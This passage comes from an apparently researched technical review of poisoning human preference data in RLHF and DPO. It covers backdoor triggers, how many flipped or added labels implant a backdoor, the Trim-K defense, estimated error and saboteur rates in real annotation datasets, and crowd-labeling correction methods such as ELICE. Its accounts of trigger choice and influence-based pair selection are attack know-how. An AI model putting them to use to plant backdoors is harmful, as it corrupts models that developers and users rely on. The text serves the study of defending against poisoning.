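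The language models trained with these reward models were harder to corrupt, and Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor did not work until they had poisoned 5 percent of the pairs. Poisoning 3 percent was enough if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice or if the attack targeted a single harmful topic, though the narrow attack had limited effect on other topics. Answers to ordinary prompts stayed as harmless as before.

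Rando and Tramèr suspect that corrupting 5 percent of the data is impractical for a real attacker. It looks more feasible given how unevenly Anthropic's early workers split the labeling. The 20 or so most active workers each supplied about 4 percent of the data on average, so two of them working together could have exceeded that share. They would also have needed to write their own prompts, as Anthropic's workers did, and to get past any checks on their labels.

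Other experiments had different goals. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make 22 language models mention a chosen company, politician or political issue in response to a trigger. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) used no trigger and reversed the labels on pairs that contained hate speech. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attempt to use DPO to implant a backdoor in a Pythia model and a Qwen model.

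| Experiment | Poisoned share | Effect on the targeted behavior | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | longer answers on 73% of prompts | reward model's safety accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% | triggered mentions rose by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model | mentions without the trigger changed by less than 2 points in most models |
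| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% | attack succeeded 30% of the time (Pythia) and 7% (Qwen) | training still improved the benchmark score |
| Entezami and Naseh | about 25% | higher rewards for text related to hate speech | accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% (DistilBERT) and from 66.7% to 63.4% (GPT-2) |

In the experiment on answer length, a small change in the reward model led to a large change in the language model. The share of test pairs in which the longer response got the higher reward rose only from 41.5 to 50.2 percent, but the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The attack did leave some visible sign, since the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent.

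Wang and colleagues also used 5 percent of the labels to promote exclamation marks, whose frequency in the model's responses rose from 1.7 to 76.3 percent. Honest annotators probably express few preferences about exclamation marks, so their labels would have done little to counteract the malicious ones.

Fu and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depends on more than the share of data poisoned. At the same 3 percent, Llama-2-7B's triggered mentions of Trump rose by 96 percentage points, while its triggered mentions of Tesla rose by 4. Larger models were not consistently safer. The average increase was 31 points for a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 78 for one with 14 billion and 54 for one with 32 billion. The effect also carried over to triggers absent from the poisoned data, which makes a backdoor harder to find by searching the data for odd phrases.

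Poisoning a whole topic is easier to notice. If a quarter of the test pairs also contained hate speech, a complete reversal on those pairs would have lowered the accuracy of both of Entezami and Naseh's reward models to about 58 percent. DistilBERT came close to this, while GPT-2 lost less than half as much. These were small models trained on about 6,200 pairs, so larger ones may respond differently.

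### Why the required share varies so much

The number of malicious labels needed depends on how many honest labels oppose them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs that compare a direct answer with an evasive one, and 8,000 of the labels favor the direct answer. An attacker who can flip labels needs 3,001 flips to reverse the majority. An attacker who can only add pairs needs 6,001, about twice as many, because adding a pair doesn't remove an honest label as a flip does. With 100,000 pairs in the same proportions, both numbers are about ten times as large, so they remain about the same share of the dataset.

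If no honest prompt contains the trigger, no honest label contradicts 100 added pairs that all favor the same behavior when it appears, whether the rest of the dataset has 10,000 pairs or 100,000. A neural network still has to learn that the trigger matters, and its general preference for harmless answers initially works against this. That may be why 212 pairs reversed only part of the ranking in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

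An attacker who can only flip existing labels cannot introduce a new trigger. Wang and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case, because annotators can typically only rank responses and unusual trigger words are easy to detect. They therefore chose as their trigger the ordinary word "How" at the start of a question. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70 percent of questions with this trigger and to 54 percent of other prompts, so the attack was less selective than one with a secret word. Their method also assumes that the attacker can see the entire dataset, which is unrealistic.

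Theory supports the distinction between general and rare behavior. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves lower and upper bounds on the number of pairs an attacker must supply to make RLHF or DPO training produce a chosen model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that an attacker who adds pairs to an existing dataset needs a number proportional to the dataset's size.

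Yang and colleagues derive a similar limit for flipped labels. They analyze a simplified form of DPO in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how probable each response is. The attacker then needs

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here g is the gradient of the training loss on the clean data, evaluated at the model the attacker wants. It measures how strongly the clean data would pull training away from that model. β is the DPO setting that controls how close the trained model stays to the original. A single flip can change the gradient by at most 2β.

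If typical clean pairs contradict the attacker's goal, g roughly doubles when the dataset doubles, because it adds up the pull of every clean pair. The attacker then needs a constant share of the labels. If clean pairs hardly ever involve the subject of the goal, g stays small however large the dataset becomes, and a constant number of labels could be enough.

The formula gives a minimum, and the required flips may not exist in a given dataset. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Their larger test on real preferences used 401 pairs and allowed the attacker up to 15 flips, so it checks the theory but doesn't measure the danger to a full-sized dataset.

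Experiments on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, support the idea that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. A backdoor required nearly the same number of poisoned documents throughout, even though the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining.

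None of the preference experiments described here shows this for preference data, because they changed the poisoned share without separately changing dataset size. A direct test would put the same 212 triggered pairs into datasets of 40,000 and 160,000 pairs. If the absolute number matters rather than the share, the backdoor should be about as strong in both.

Rando and Tramèr offer one hint that the poisoned share matters during reinforcement learning. Two passes at a poisoned share of 3 percent exposed the model to more triggered prompts than one pass at 5 percent, but produced a weaker backdoor. This does not settle the question, because seeing the same prompts twice is not equivalent to seeing more distinct prompts.

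### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

In RLHF, the attacker's labels influence the language model only through the reward model. The language model has to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers would reuse the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, so the trigger would appear there too. If developers used new prompts, the trigger would rarely appear, and the backdoor would probably be harder to transfer to the language model.

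DPO has no such intermediate step. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models on the same harmlessness data. They report that poisoning 0.5 percent of the pairs was enough for DPO, while RLHF required at least 4 percent. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's responses were after five passes through the data.

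| Poisoned share | Harmfulness, pairs chosen at random | Harmfulness, pairs chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the pairs, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as poisoning 4 percent chosen at random. The low figure for DPO therefore depends on choosing the pairs carefully, and without that DPO was about as hard to poison as RLHF. Choosing them required access to a model already trained on the clean data, which ordinary annotators would rarely have. The pairs that mattered most for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models, so an attacker who chose pairs using the wrong model would gain little.

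The number of training passes also mattered. After two passes, carefully choosing 0.5 percent of the pairs raised the rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random pairs. The weak results in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* came from a single pass, which may partly explain why even poisoning 10 percent of the data had limited success. That paper also suggests that DPO's use of relative probabilities may have played a part, because it does not necessarily make the preferred response likely in absolute terms.

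Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed far more poisoned data. Flipping 25 percent of the labels on carefully chosen pairs did about as much harm as flipping 50 percent at random. The difference between attacks with and without a trigger is much larger than the one between DPO and RLHF. It fits the earlier arithmetic, because making a model more harmful on every prompt means overcoming the honest labels on every prompt.

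### Whether targeted poisoning has a threshold of its own

Crowd labels reverse at a predictable point because right and wrong answers are symmetric. No similar argument establishes a fixed threshold for targeted poisoning, and its measured effects follow curves of different shapes.

In Rando and Tramèr's reward model, accuracy on triggered prompts fell by 31 percentage points when 0.5 percent of the pairs (212) were poisoned, and by only 14 more when the share rose to 5 percent. If there is a sharp bend, it lies below the smallest share they tested. Fu and colleagues describe the effect of their attacks as log-linear in the poisoned share, which means it has no sudden jump.

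Flips aimed at a model's general behavior also have a steadily growing effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) measures how far its simplified DPO model moved from the one trained on clean labels, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to responses. On Anthropic's data, the divergence was 0.015 with 5 percent of labels flipped, 0.034 with 10 percent, 0.083 with 20 percent and 0.120 with 30 percent. It grew roughly in proportion to the share of labels flipped, even at the lowest shares.

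Responses written by fully trained language models come closer to showing a threshold. In the RLHF experiment, the backdoor appeared as the poisoned share rose from 4 to 5 percent. With DPO and randomly chosen pairs, harmfulness did not increase at poisoned shares of up to 1 percent but was clearly higher at 4 percent.

A gradual change inside the model could produce this pattern. Rando and Tramèr had their models always pick the most probable next token, so a harmful answer could become steadily more probable without any visible effect until it overtook the harmless one. That point should depend on the training. A second pass of reinforcement learning lowered the required share to 3 percent in their experiment, and careful selection lowered it to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent in the DPO experiment. The tested shares are too far apart to show how abrupt these changes are.

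### A defense without trusted labels

Removing suspicious training pairs can make harmful answers more common. Wang and colleagues discarded the 5 percent of pairs that their reward model fitted worst. This lowered the share of prompts with longer answers from 73 to 65 percent, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 12.0 percent.

Trim-K, a defense that Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, scores each pair by the distance between the features of its two responses, multiplied by β. In the simplified form of DPO, this score is exactly how much reversing the label would change the gradient. The score does not depend on which response the label favors, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot alter it. Developers remove the K pairs with the highest scores and train on the rest, without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

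The method comes with a guarantee against any attack that flips at most K labels. If the dataset has N pairs and δ is the highest score among the removed pairs' successors in the ranking, the flips that survive can change the average gradient by at most

Kδ / (N − K)

Adding the effect of losing the removed pairs limits how far the trained model can end up from the clean one, however long training lasts. The proof applies only to the simplified model, requires its parameters to stay within a bounded region during training, and fails if the attacker flips more than K labels.

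This limit does not show that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. With ordinary DPO, K flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The general formula for Trim-K's limit includes the same amount for the possible harm from removing those pairs, so Trim-K's limit is never lower. Trimming helps only if the removed pairs were mostly harmful or the remaining data can replace the training signal they provided.

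Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. They flipped 48,000 of the labels (30 percent) and set K to that number. In some runs, they also added a penalty that kept the model closer to its starting point. The table gives the KL divergence from the model trained on clean labels, so lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at an opposite model |
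|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 came entirely from training on less data, since removing the same pairs from a clean dataset also gave 0.018. Giving high-scoring pairs less weight instead of removing them reduced the divergence on clean data to 0.007. These figures measure distance from the clean model, so they do not show whether the responses became worse.

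Trimming alone did more harm than good against the attack aimed at an opposite model. It removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs, along with about 28,000 correct ones, and a quarter of the remaining labels were still wrong. The penalty provided most of the protection, and trimming added a little more. But the penalty moved the model by 0.069 even when every label was correct.

The rDPO variant, which corrects for a known rate of random flips, was the best method in the first column and by far the worst in the last. Its correction assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the content of the pairs, and a deliberate attack violates that assumption. Performing well against random flips is therefore poor evidence that a method will withstand an attacker.

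This defense is harder to justify against smaller attacks. In tests with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, Trim-K with the penalty reduced the divergence when the attacker had flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels. At 5 percent, it at least doubled the divergence on all three datasets, because the defense changed the model more than the attack did. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes only labels, so it does not cover an annotator who writes a trigger into the prompts.

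## How close real preference datasets are to the threshold

In the preference datasets that researchers have checked, probably between 13 and 37 percent of labels are wrong. This is below the 50 percent threshold, above which most labels would favor the worse response, but in the datasets with the most errors, a moderate number of malicious annotators could push the error rate past that threshold. Most of these estimates are based on how often two people agree on the same pair, which measures accuracy only indirectly.

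### From agreement to accuracy

The best-known figure describes Anthropic's early data. Bai and colleagues compared their workers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 pairs and found that they agreed about 63 percent of the time. If two people are each right with probability a and make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

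This equals 0.63 when a is about 0.75, which would mean each person labels about a quarter of the pairs wrong. With so few pairs, sampling error allows an accuracy anywhere from about 70 to 80 percent. As with crowd labels, an accuracy of 25 percent would fit equally well.

Ouyang and colleagues selected their contractors with a test, and these contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Members of a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. Wu had 50 new participants judge pairs from Anthropic's test data, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time.

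| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Accuracy if both are equally good | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and workers | 63% | 75% | 25% |
| Wu's participants and Anthropic's existing labels | 56.1% | 67% | 33% |
| InstructGPT's contractors with each other | 72.6% | 84% | 16% |
| InstructGPT's second group with each other | 77.3% | 87% | 13% |

The second row may partly reflect a difference in the questions, since Wu asked for the better response, while Anthropic's workers had judged either helpfulness or harm. If the existing labels were right 75 percent of the time, Wu's participants were right only 62 percent.

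Equal accuracy is also a generous assumption for Anthropic's workers. If the researchers were always right, the workers were right on 63 percent of pairs. But Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, which implies an accuracy of 84 percent. If Anthropic's researchers were that accurate, their workers were right about 69 percent of the time.

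Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose the better response is obvious to everyone in 26 percent of pairs, and people choose at random on the rest. Two people would again agree 63 percent of the time, but each would be right on only 63 percent of pairs. If the workers were no better than the researchers and no worse than chance on any kind of pair, their accuracy was between 63 and 75 percent.

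Shared mistakes could push annotators' accuracy lower. If two people both favor longer responses, they will often agree when they are wrong. In the extreme case, two people whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.26 could agree 63 percent of the time while being right only half the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction. It proposes ways to test this but has no measurements yet.

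Bai and colleagues think the quality of their workers probably improved during the project, so 63 percent may be too low for the later data. But they had already left out the comparisons on which workers felt least strongly. Their figure is in line with *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which cites papers from 2023 for noise "often exceeding 20%" in real preference datasets.

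By the reversal formula given earlier, if honest workers are right 63 to 75 percent of the time, saboteurs who always pick the worse response must supply 21 to 34 percent of the labels to reverse the average label. In Anthropic's early workforce, that would have taken six to nine of the 20 or so most active people. If they had merely mixed up which answer was which, it would have taken 13.

### Pairs that look mislabeled

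Another estimate comes from comparing each label with the pattern in all the others. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each on a different random ordering of the pairs, and averaged the models' reward margins for every pair. For about 25 percent of pairs, the average margin favored the response that the worker had rejected, even though the models had trained on that worker's label.

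They then sorted the pairs by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. On a validation set, the models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two tenths did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

GPT-4's judgments broadly supported the sorting. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96 percent of the 500 validation pairs with the highest margins, 54 percent of pairs with margins near zero, and 16 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins.

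The 25 percent figure matches the estimate from agreement, but this may be partly coincidence. Reward models make mistakes, which raises the figure, and they partly memorize wrong labels, which lowers it. They also count unusual but sincere preferences as mistakes. The worse-than-chance results don't mean that any particular subject has passed the reversal threshold, because sorting pairs this way would collect wrong labels at the bottom of any dataset, even if the mistakes were scattered at random.

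### Why labels are wrong

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. Systematic mistakes are the greater concern here because annotators who make the same mistake can outvote the honest majority, while random mistakes only weaken it.

Annotators who guess at random can't make labels favor the worse response on average, but they make it easier for saboteurs to do so. If honest annotators are right 85 percent of the time, saboteurs who always choose the worse response need to supply about 41 percent of the labels. If a fifth of all labels are guesses, the saboteurs need only about 33 percent.

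*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to reporting a measured spammer rate for preference data. Of 22 candidate datasets, only two still included the answers of known spammers. Spammers made up 15 percent of the annotators in a set of AI safety ratings and 19 percent in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Neither dataset contains preference pairs, but if a preference dataset had the same share of spammers and they all guessed, their mistakes would make up 8 to 10 percent of its labels.

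Some annotators now have chatbots do their work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this, and one contractor said they saw it "all the time." Futurism reports that the magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents describing gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning from contributors to a Scale AI program that trained Google's models in 2023 and 2024.

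*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed chatbot use. It also cites two other studies. In one, 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. The other found that AI-generated responses can pass standard quality checks, so these checks may also miss bots in paid surveys.

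These figures are for written answers, and workers may be less tempted to use a chatbot when they only have to choose between two responses. A chatbot's choice might also be more accurate than a tired worker's. The larger problem is that workers who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes, so their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy, as it can when annotators collude.

An annotator who misunderstands the task and swaps the two answers cancels out an equally careful annotator who labels them correctly, so this confusion moves a dataset toward the threshold as much as deliberate swapping does. Unclear instructions can also mislead most of a workforce at once. The 70 full-time workers who labeled the safety dataset in *BeaverTails* (2023) disagreed with the research team about what made a response to a harmful question harmless. The team decided that its criteria had been too simple,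 and agreement rose by about 15 percent after it changed them.

Software bugs can have the same effect. Wu recounts that fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. UltraFeedback has several responses per prompt, so a new first choice doesn't necessarily reverse the preference within a given pair. Still, this one bug changed far more labels than a few malicious annotators could have.

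Honest annotators have different tastes, and the threshold is lower for pairs they disagree on. If they favor one response by 55 to 45, malicious annotators need only 9 percent of the labels to reverse the majority, as calculated earlier. According to *Diverging Preferences*, annotators clearly disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

Three of the researchers examined 50 such pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed. Length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, and formatting to 20 and 32 percent. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14 and 24 percent. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text of the responses, so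 if a careless or malicious annotator had chosen the shorter response, the disagreement could have looked like one about length.

No published study appears to have measured the share of malicious annotators in a preference dataset. However, at least one contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is reasonable when all those people are judging the same general quality, but less so for a rare subject that few of them label.

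Agreement rates set only a loose upper limit on the share of labels that came from saboteurs. If the saboteurs at Anthropic were always wrong and every other worker was always right, the saboteurs could have supplied at most 37 percent of the labels, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to the researchers' mistakes. The same agreement rate is also possible with no saboteurs.

All of these rates come from paid workers and recruited participants. Companies can also train models on the ratings people give while using a product, but one person may hold many accounts on it. A small share of malicious users could then supply a large share of the labels, so these rates are a poor guide to that risk.

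### Whether annotators hold the preferences they record

Even a careful annotator may have no firm preference between two responses. Wu tested this with a technique from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly replaces what someone has chosen. Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific, and each judged 20 pairs and then justified half of their choices in writing. In four cases per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected.

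Participants objected in only 9 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate."

Wu made the swap after participants had chosen, so the original choices were still on record. The result therefore does not show that 91 percent of labels are unreliable. The page showed only one response, which made the swap harder to spot, and some people may have noticed without saying so. About 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

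The experiment suggests that a plausible written justification is poor evidence that a label is right, and that annotators would rarely catch a software error that reversed their choices, even if they saw the result.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators in PRISM who contradicted themselves. Some had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, on a 100-point scale. One gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which such scores differed by at least 15 points and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference.

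Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They measured each person's consistency by comparing how much the person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied in a random selection. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

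That result came from votes among five annotators drawn at random. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. A fair test would also include randomly chosen halves, because small votes on borderline prompts change easily.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a correction. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so an annotator who judges each one carefully may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing annotators who look inconsistent would improve a reward model.

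Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators. Some annotators could still be malicious, because someone who always picks the worse response is perfectly consistent and would pass the consistency test. An honest person with weak preferences might fail it.

### When taste divides people

The estimates above treat some labels as wrong, which makes sense only if preferences have right answers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines and similar mistakes. It treats disagreement as information worth keeping when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences.

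In one of the pairs that Wang, Zheng and colleagues classify as ambiguous, a user asks for help setting up a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user and the other asks what kind of program the user wants, so an annotator could choose either without making a mistake.

If 60 percent of people like long answers and 40 percent like short ones, 40 percent of the labels go against the majority even though everyone answered sincerely. If that 40 percent were instead saboteurs who picked the short answers, the labels would be the same. Someone who denies that preferences have right answers can therefore argue that a flip rate is meaningless here, and that removing the minority only imposes the majority's taste.

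Fleisig and colleagues found evidence for this objection when they tested three common ways of finding spammers from their answers. The methods often removed people who merely disagreed. On the Mechanical Turk survey, none of the three classified annotators more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. Most spammers' answers looked much like other people's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than choose at random. Removing more than about 5 percent of annotators moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine participants.

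Training can also erase the minority's view even when their labels stay in the data. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

The objection holds for matters of taste, but many pairs can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the annotators. Some responses are false, and others break a rule the designers set, as when a chatbot gives out a singer's home address instead of refusing. Coyne argues that checking labels against the designers' own answers makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers. Measuring agreement between annotators also makes sense in that case, and when annotators provide evidence about facts. It isn't appropriate when annotators represent the public, because a representative group may well disagree.

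For pairs with a right answer, the 63 percent agreement figure is probably too low. Suppose 40 percent of Anthropic's pairs were matters of taste, on which two people agreed half the time. Agreement on the remaining pairs would then have been about 72 percent, which implies that each person was right about 83 percent of the time. The error rate on those pairs would have been about 17 percent, well below the 50 percent needed to reverse the preference.

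Pairs with clear answers can also separate dissenters from some saboteurs. A dissenter who likes short responses will still usually prefer a true one to a false one. On 20 factual pairs that honest people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, a dissenter should get about 18 right, while a saboteur who reverses every answer should get about two. Repeating questions helps identify guessers, who would contradict themselves about half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, which raises the cost of labeling by about the same percentage.

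Neither check would catch a saboteur who answers factual questions honestly and lies only about taste. When annotators represent the public, it isn't clear that their answers need checking, since an insincere vote for short responses has the same effect as a sincere one. But one person voting many times would distort the result, and preventing that requires checking annotators' identities.

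## How far a few trusted labels delay the collapse in crowd-labeling

No one can tell from crowd labels alone whether they are mostly right or mostly reversed, but a single trusted label is sometimes enough to tell. In the simulations where the Dawid-Skene method mislabeled nearly every chess position, an expert who checked one position at random would almost certainly have found a mistake. Reversing all the labels would then have corrected nearly all of them.

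Using trusted labels to decide whether to reverse all the crowd's labels works only when nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong. If 45 percent are right, reversing them all raises accuracy to 55 percent. In such cases, trusted labels are more useful for finding out how reliable each annotator is.

### How ELICE scores annotators

Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi's method, Expert Label Injected Crowd Estimation (ELICE), scores every annotator on a few randomly chosen items that an expert has labeled. In version 1, an annotator's score α is the share of these items they got right minus the share they got wrong. This estimates the reliability score 2p − 1 introduced earlier.

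The method also estimates how easy each item is. For an expert-labeled item, the ease β is the share of annotators who were right. For any other item, the method first takes a vote weighted by the annotators' scores, and β is the share of annotators who agree with that provisional answer. In the final vote, each annotator's answer gets the weight

σ(αβ)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. This function is never negative, so version 1 can give malicious annotators less weight but cannot reverse their answers.

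Version 2 can. If an annotator was right on a share p of the expert-labeled items, the new score is

α = (2p − 1)(1 − H), where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. If someone is close to guessing, multiplying by 1 − H pulls their score toward zero. The ease β now comes from a similar formula and runs from 0 to 2. The weight becomes σ(3|αβ|), and the method reverses the answers of anyone whose score is negative.

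Suppose five annotators label photographs as cat or dog, and an expert has labeled ten of the photographs. On another photograph, which shows a cat, two annotators say cat and three say dog.

| Annotator | Right on the expert's ten | Answer | Weight in version 1 | Weight in version 2 | Version 2 counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | cat | 0.58 | 0.78 | cat |
| B | 8 | cat | 0.56 | 0.62 | cat |
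| C | 6 | dog | 0.52 | 0.50 | dog |
| D | 1 | dog | 0.42 | 0.78 | cat |
| E | 1 | dog | 0.42 | 0.78 | cat |

A majority vote gives dog, and so does version 1, by 1.36 to 1.14. Version 2 reverses the votes of D and E and gives cat, by 2.96 to 0.50.

Version 1 gets the right answer in its provisional vote, which uses the raw scores. These can be negative, so D and E count toward cat. The final vote discards this information. If every annotator were either always right or always wrong, version 1 would delay the collapse only from 50 percent malicious annotators to about 60 percent.

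Version 2 has a weakness too, because it gives too much weight to annotators who do little better than guess. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi want guessers to have little influence, but σ(0) is one half, so the weights run from 0.5 to 1. Only an annotator who gets exactly half the expert's items right has zero weight. C, who is barely better than a guesser, gets about two thirds of A's weight, whereas the ideal weights for a vote, described earlier, would give A more than five times as much weight as C.

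### Results in simulations and with real workers

The next table returns to the simulations with more than 70 percent bad annotators. It gives results for a variant of version 2 that groups similar items and has the expert label the same number from each group. Choosing the items purely at random gave nearly the same accuracy.

| Dataset | Expert labels | Share of items | Majority vote | ELICE version 2 |
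|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 20 | 0.25% | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| Chess | 8 | 0.25% | 8.2% | 98.7% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 8 | 0.8% | 8.1% | 99.6% |
| Breast Cancer | 8 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 98.8% |
| Iris | 4 | 4% | 3% | 98% |

Version 1 was right on roughly 60 to 75 percent of items. Both versions had the same expert labels, so version 2 improved entirely because it used them differently.

GLAD, the method that also estimates how hard each item is, has a variant that accepts known labels as input. In these simulations, the variant labeled at most 1 percent of items correctly, no better than ordinary GLAD. It treats the known labels as a few extra data points in an estimate that covers the whole dataset. That estimate probably starts close to the majority's wrong answers, and a handful of known labels among hundreds or thousands of items are too few to correct it.

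ELICE did less well with real workers. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi had six Mechanical Turk workers label 100 images for each of four tasks. One task used the mammograms described earlier, and the other three each used a set of photographs of faces, which workers sorted by race. ELICE received eight randomly chosen expert labels per task, and its results are averages over 100 such random choices.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | ELICE version 1 | ELICE version 2 |
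|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Caucasian | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Hispanic or Asian | 52.0% | 45.0% | 67.9% | 76.5% |
| Multiracial or other | 65.0% | 61.0% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Malignant tumor or other | 55.0% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 77.0% |

Version 2 was much better than majority vote on two tasks and worse on the multiracial one, where most workers were wrong on 30 to 50 percent of the images. Eight expert labels are too few to judge such workers. A worker who is right 60 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of getting fewer than half of eight items right, and version 2 then reverses all their answers. The same worker has a 23 percent chance of getting exactly half right, in which case version 2 ignores their answers.

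When workers had to tell Hispanic from Asian faces, some were wrong less than 15 percent of the time and the rest more than 48 percent. Any one of the accurate workers would have been much more accurate than ELICE. ELICE probably did worse because it gives so much weight to workers who guess.

The simulations make the method look better than it is because their annotators are easier to judge. The average malicious annotator in them mislabels 82.5 percent of items and has only a 0.6 percent chance of getting more than half of eight items right. Every simulated annotator also labeled every item, so each expert label could be used to check all 20. If each had instead labeled 100 random chess positions out of the 3,196, a typical annotator would have labeled none of the eight that the expert labeled.

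The simulated experts never made mistakes. Version 3 of ELICE is meant for experts who do make mistakes, and it supplements their labels by comparing annotators with one another. It labeled 95 to 98 percent of items correctly in the same simulations, slightly fewer than version 2.

### How many gold questions it takes

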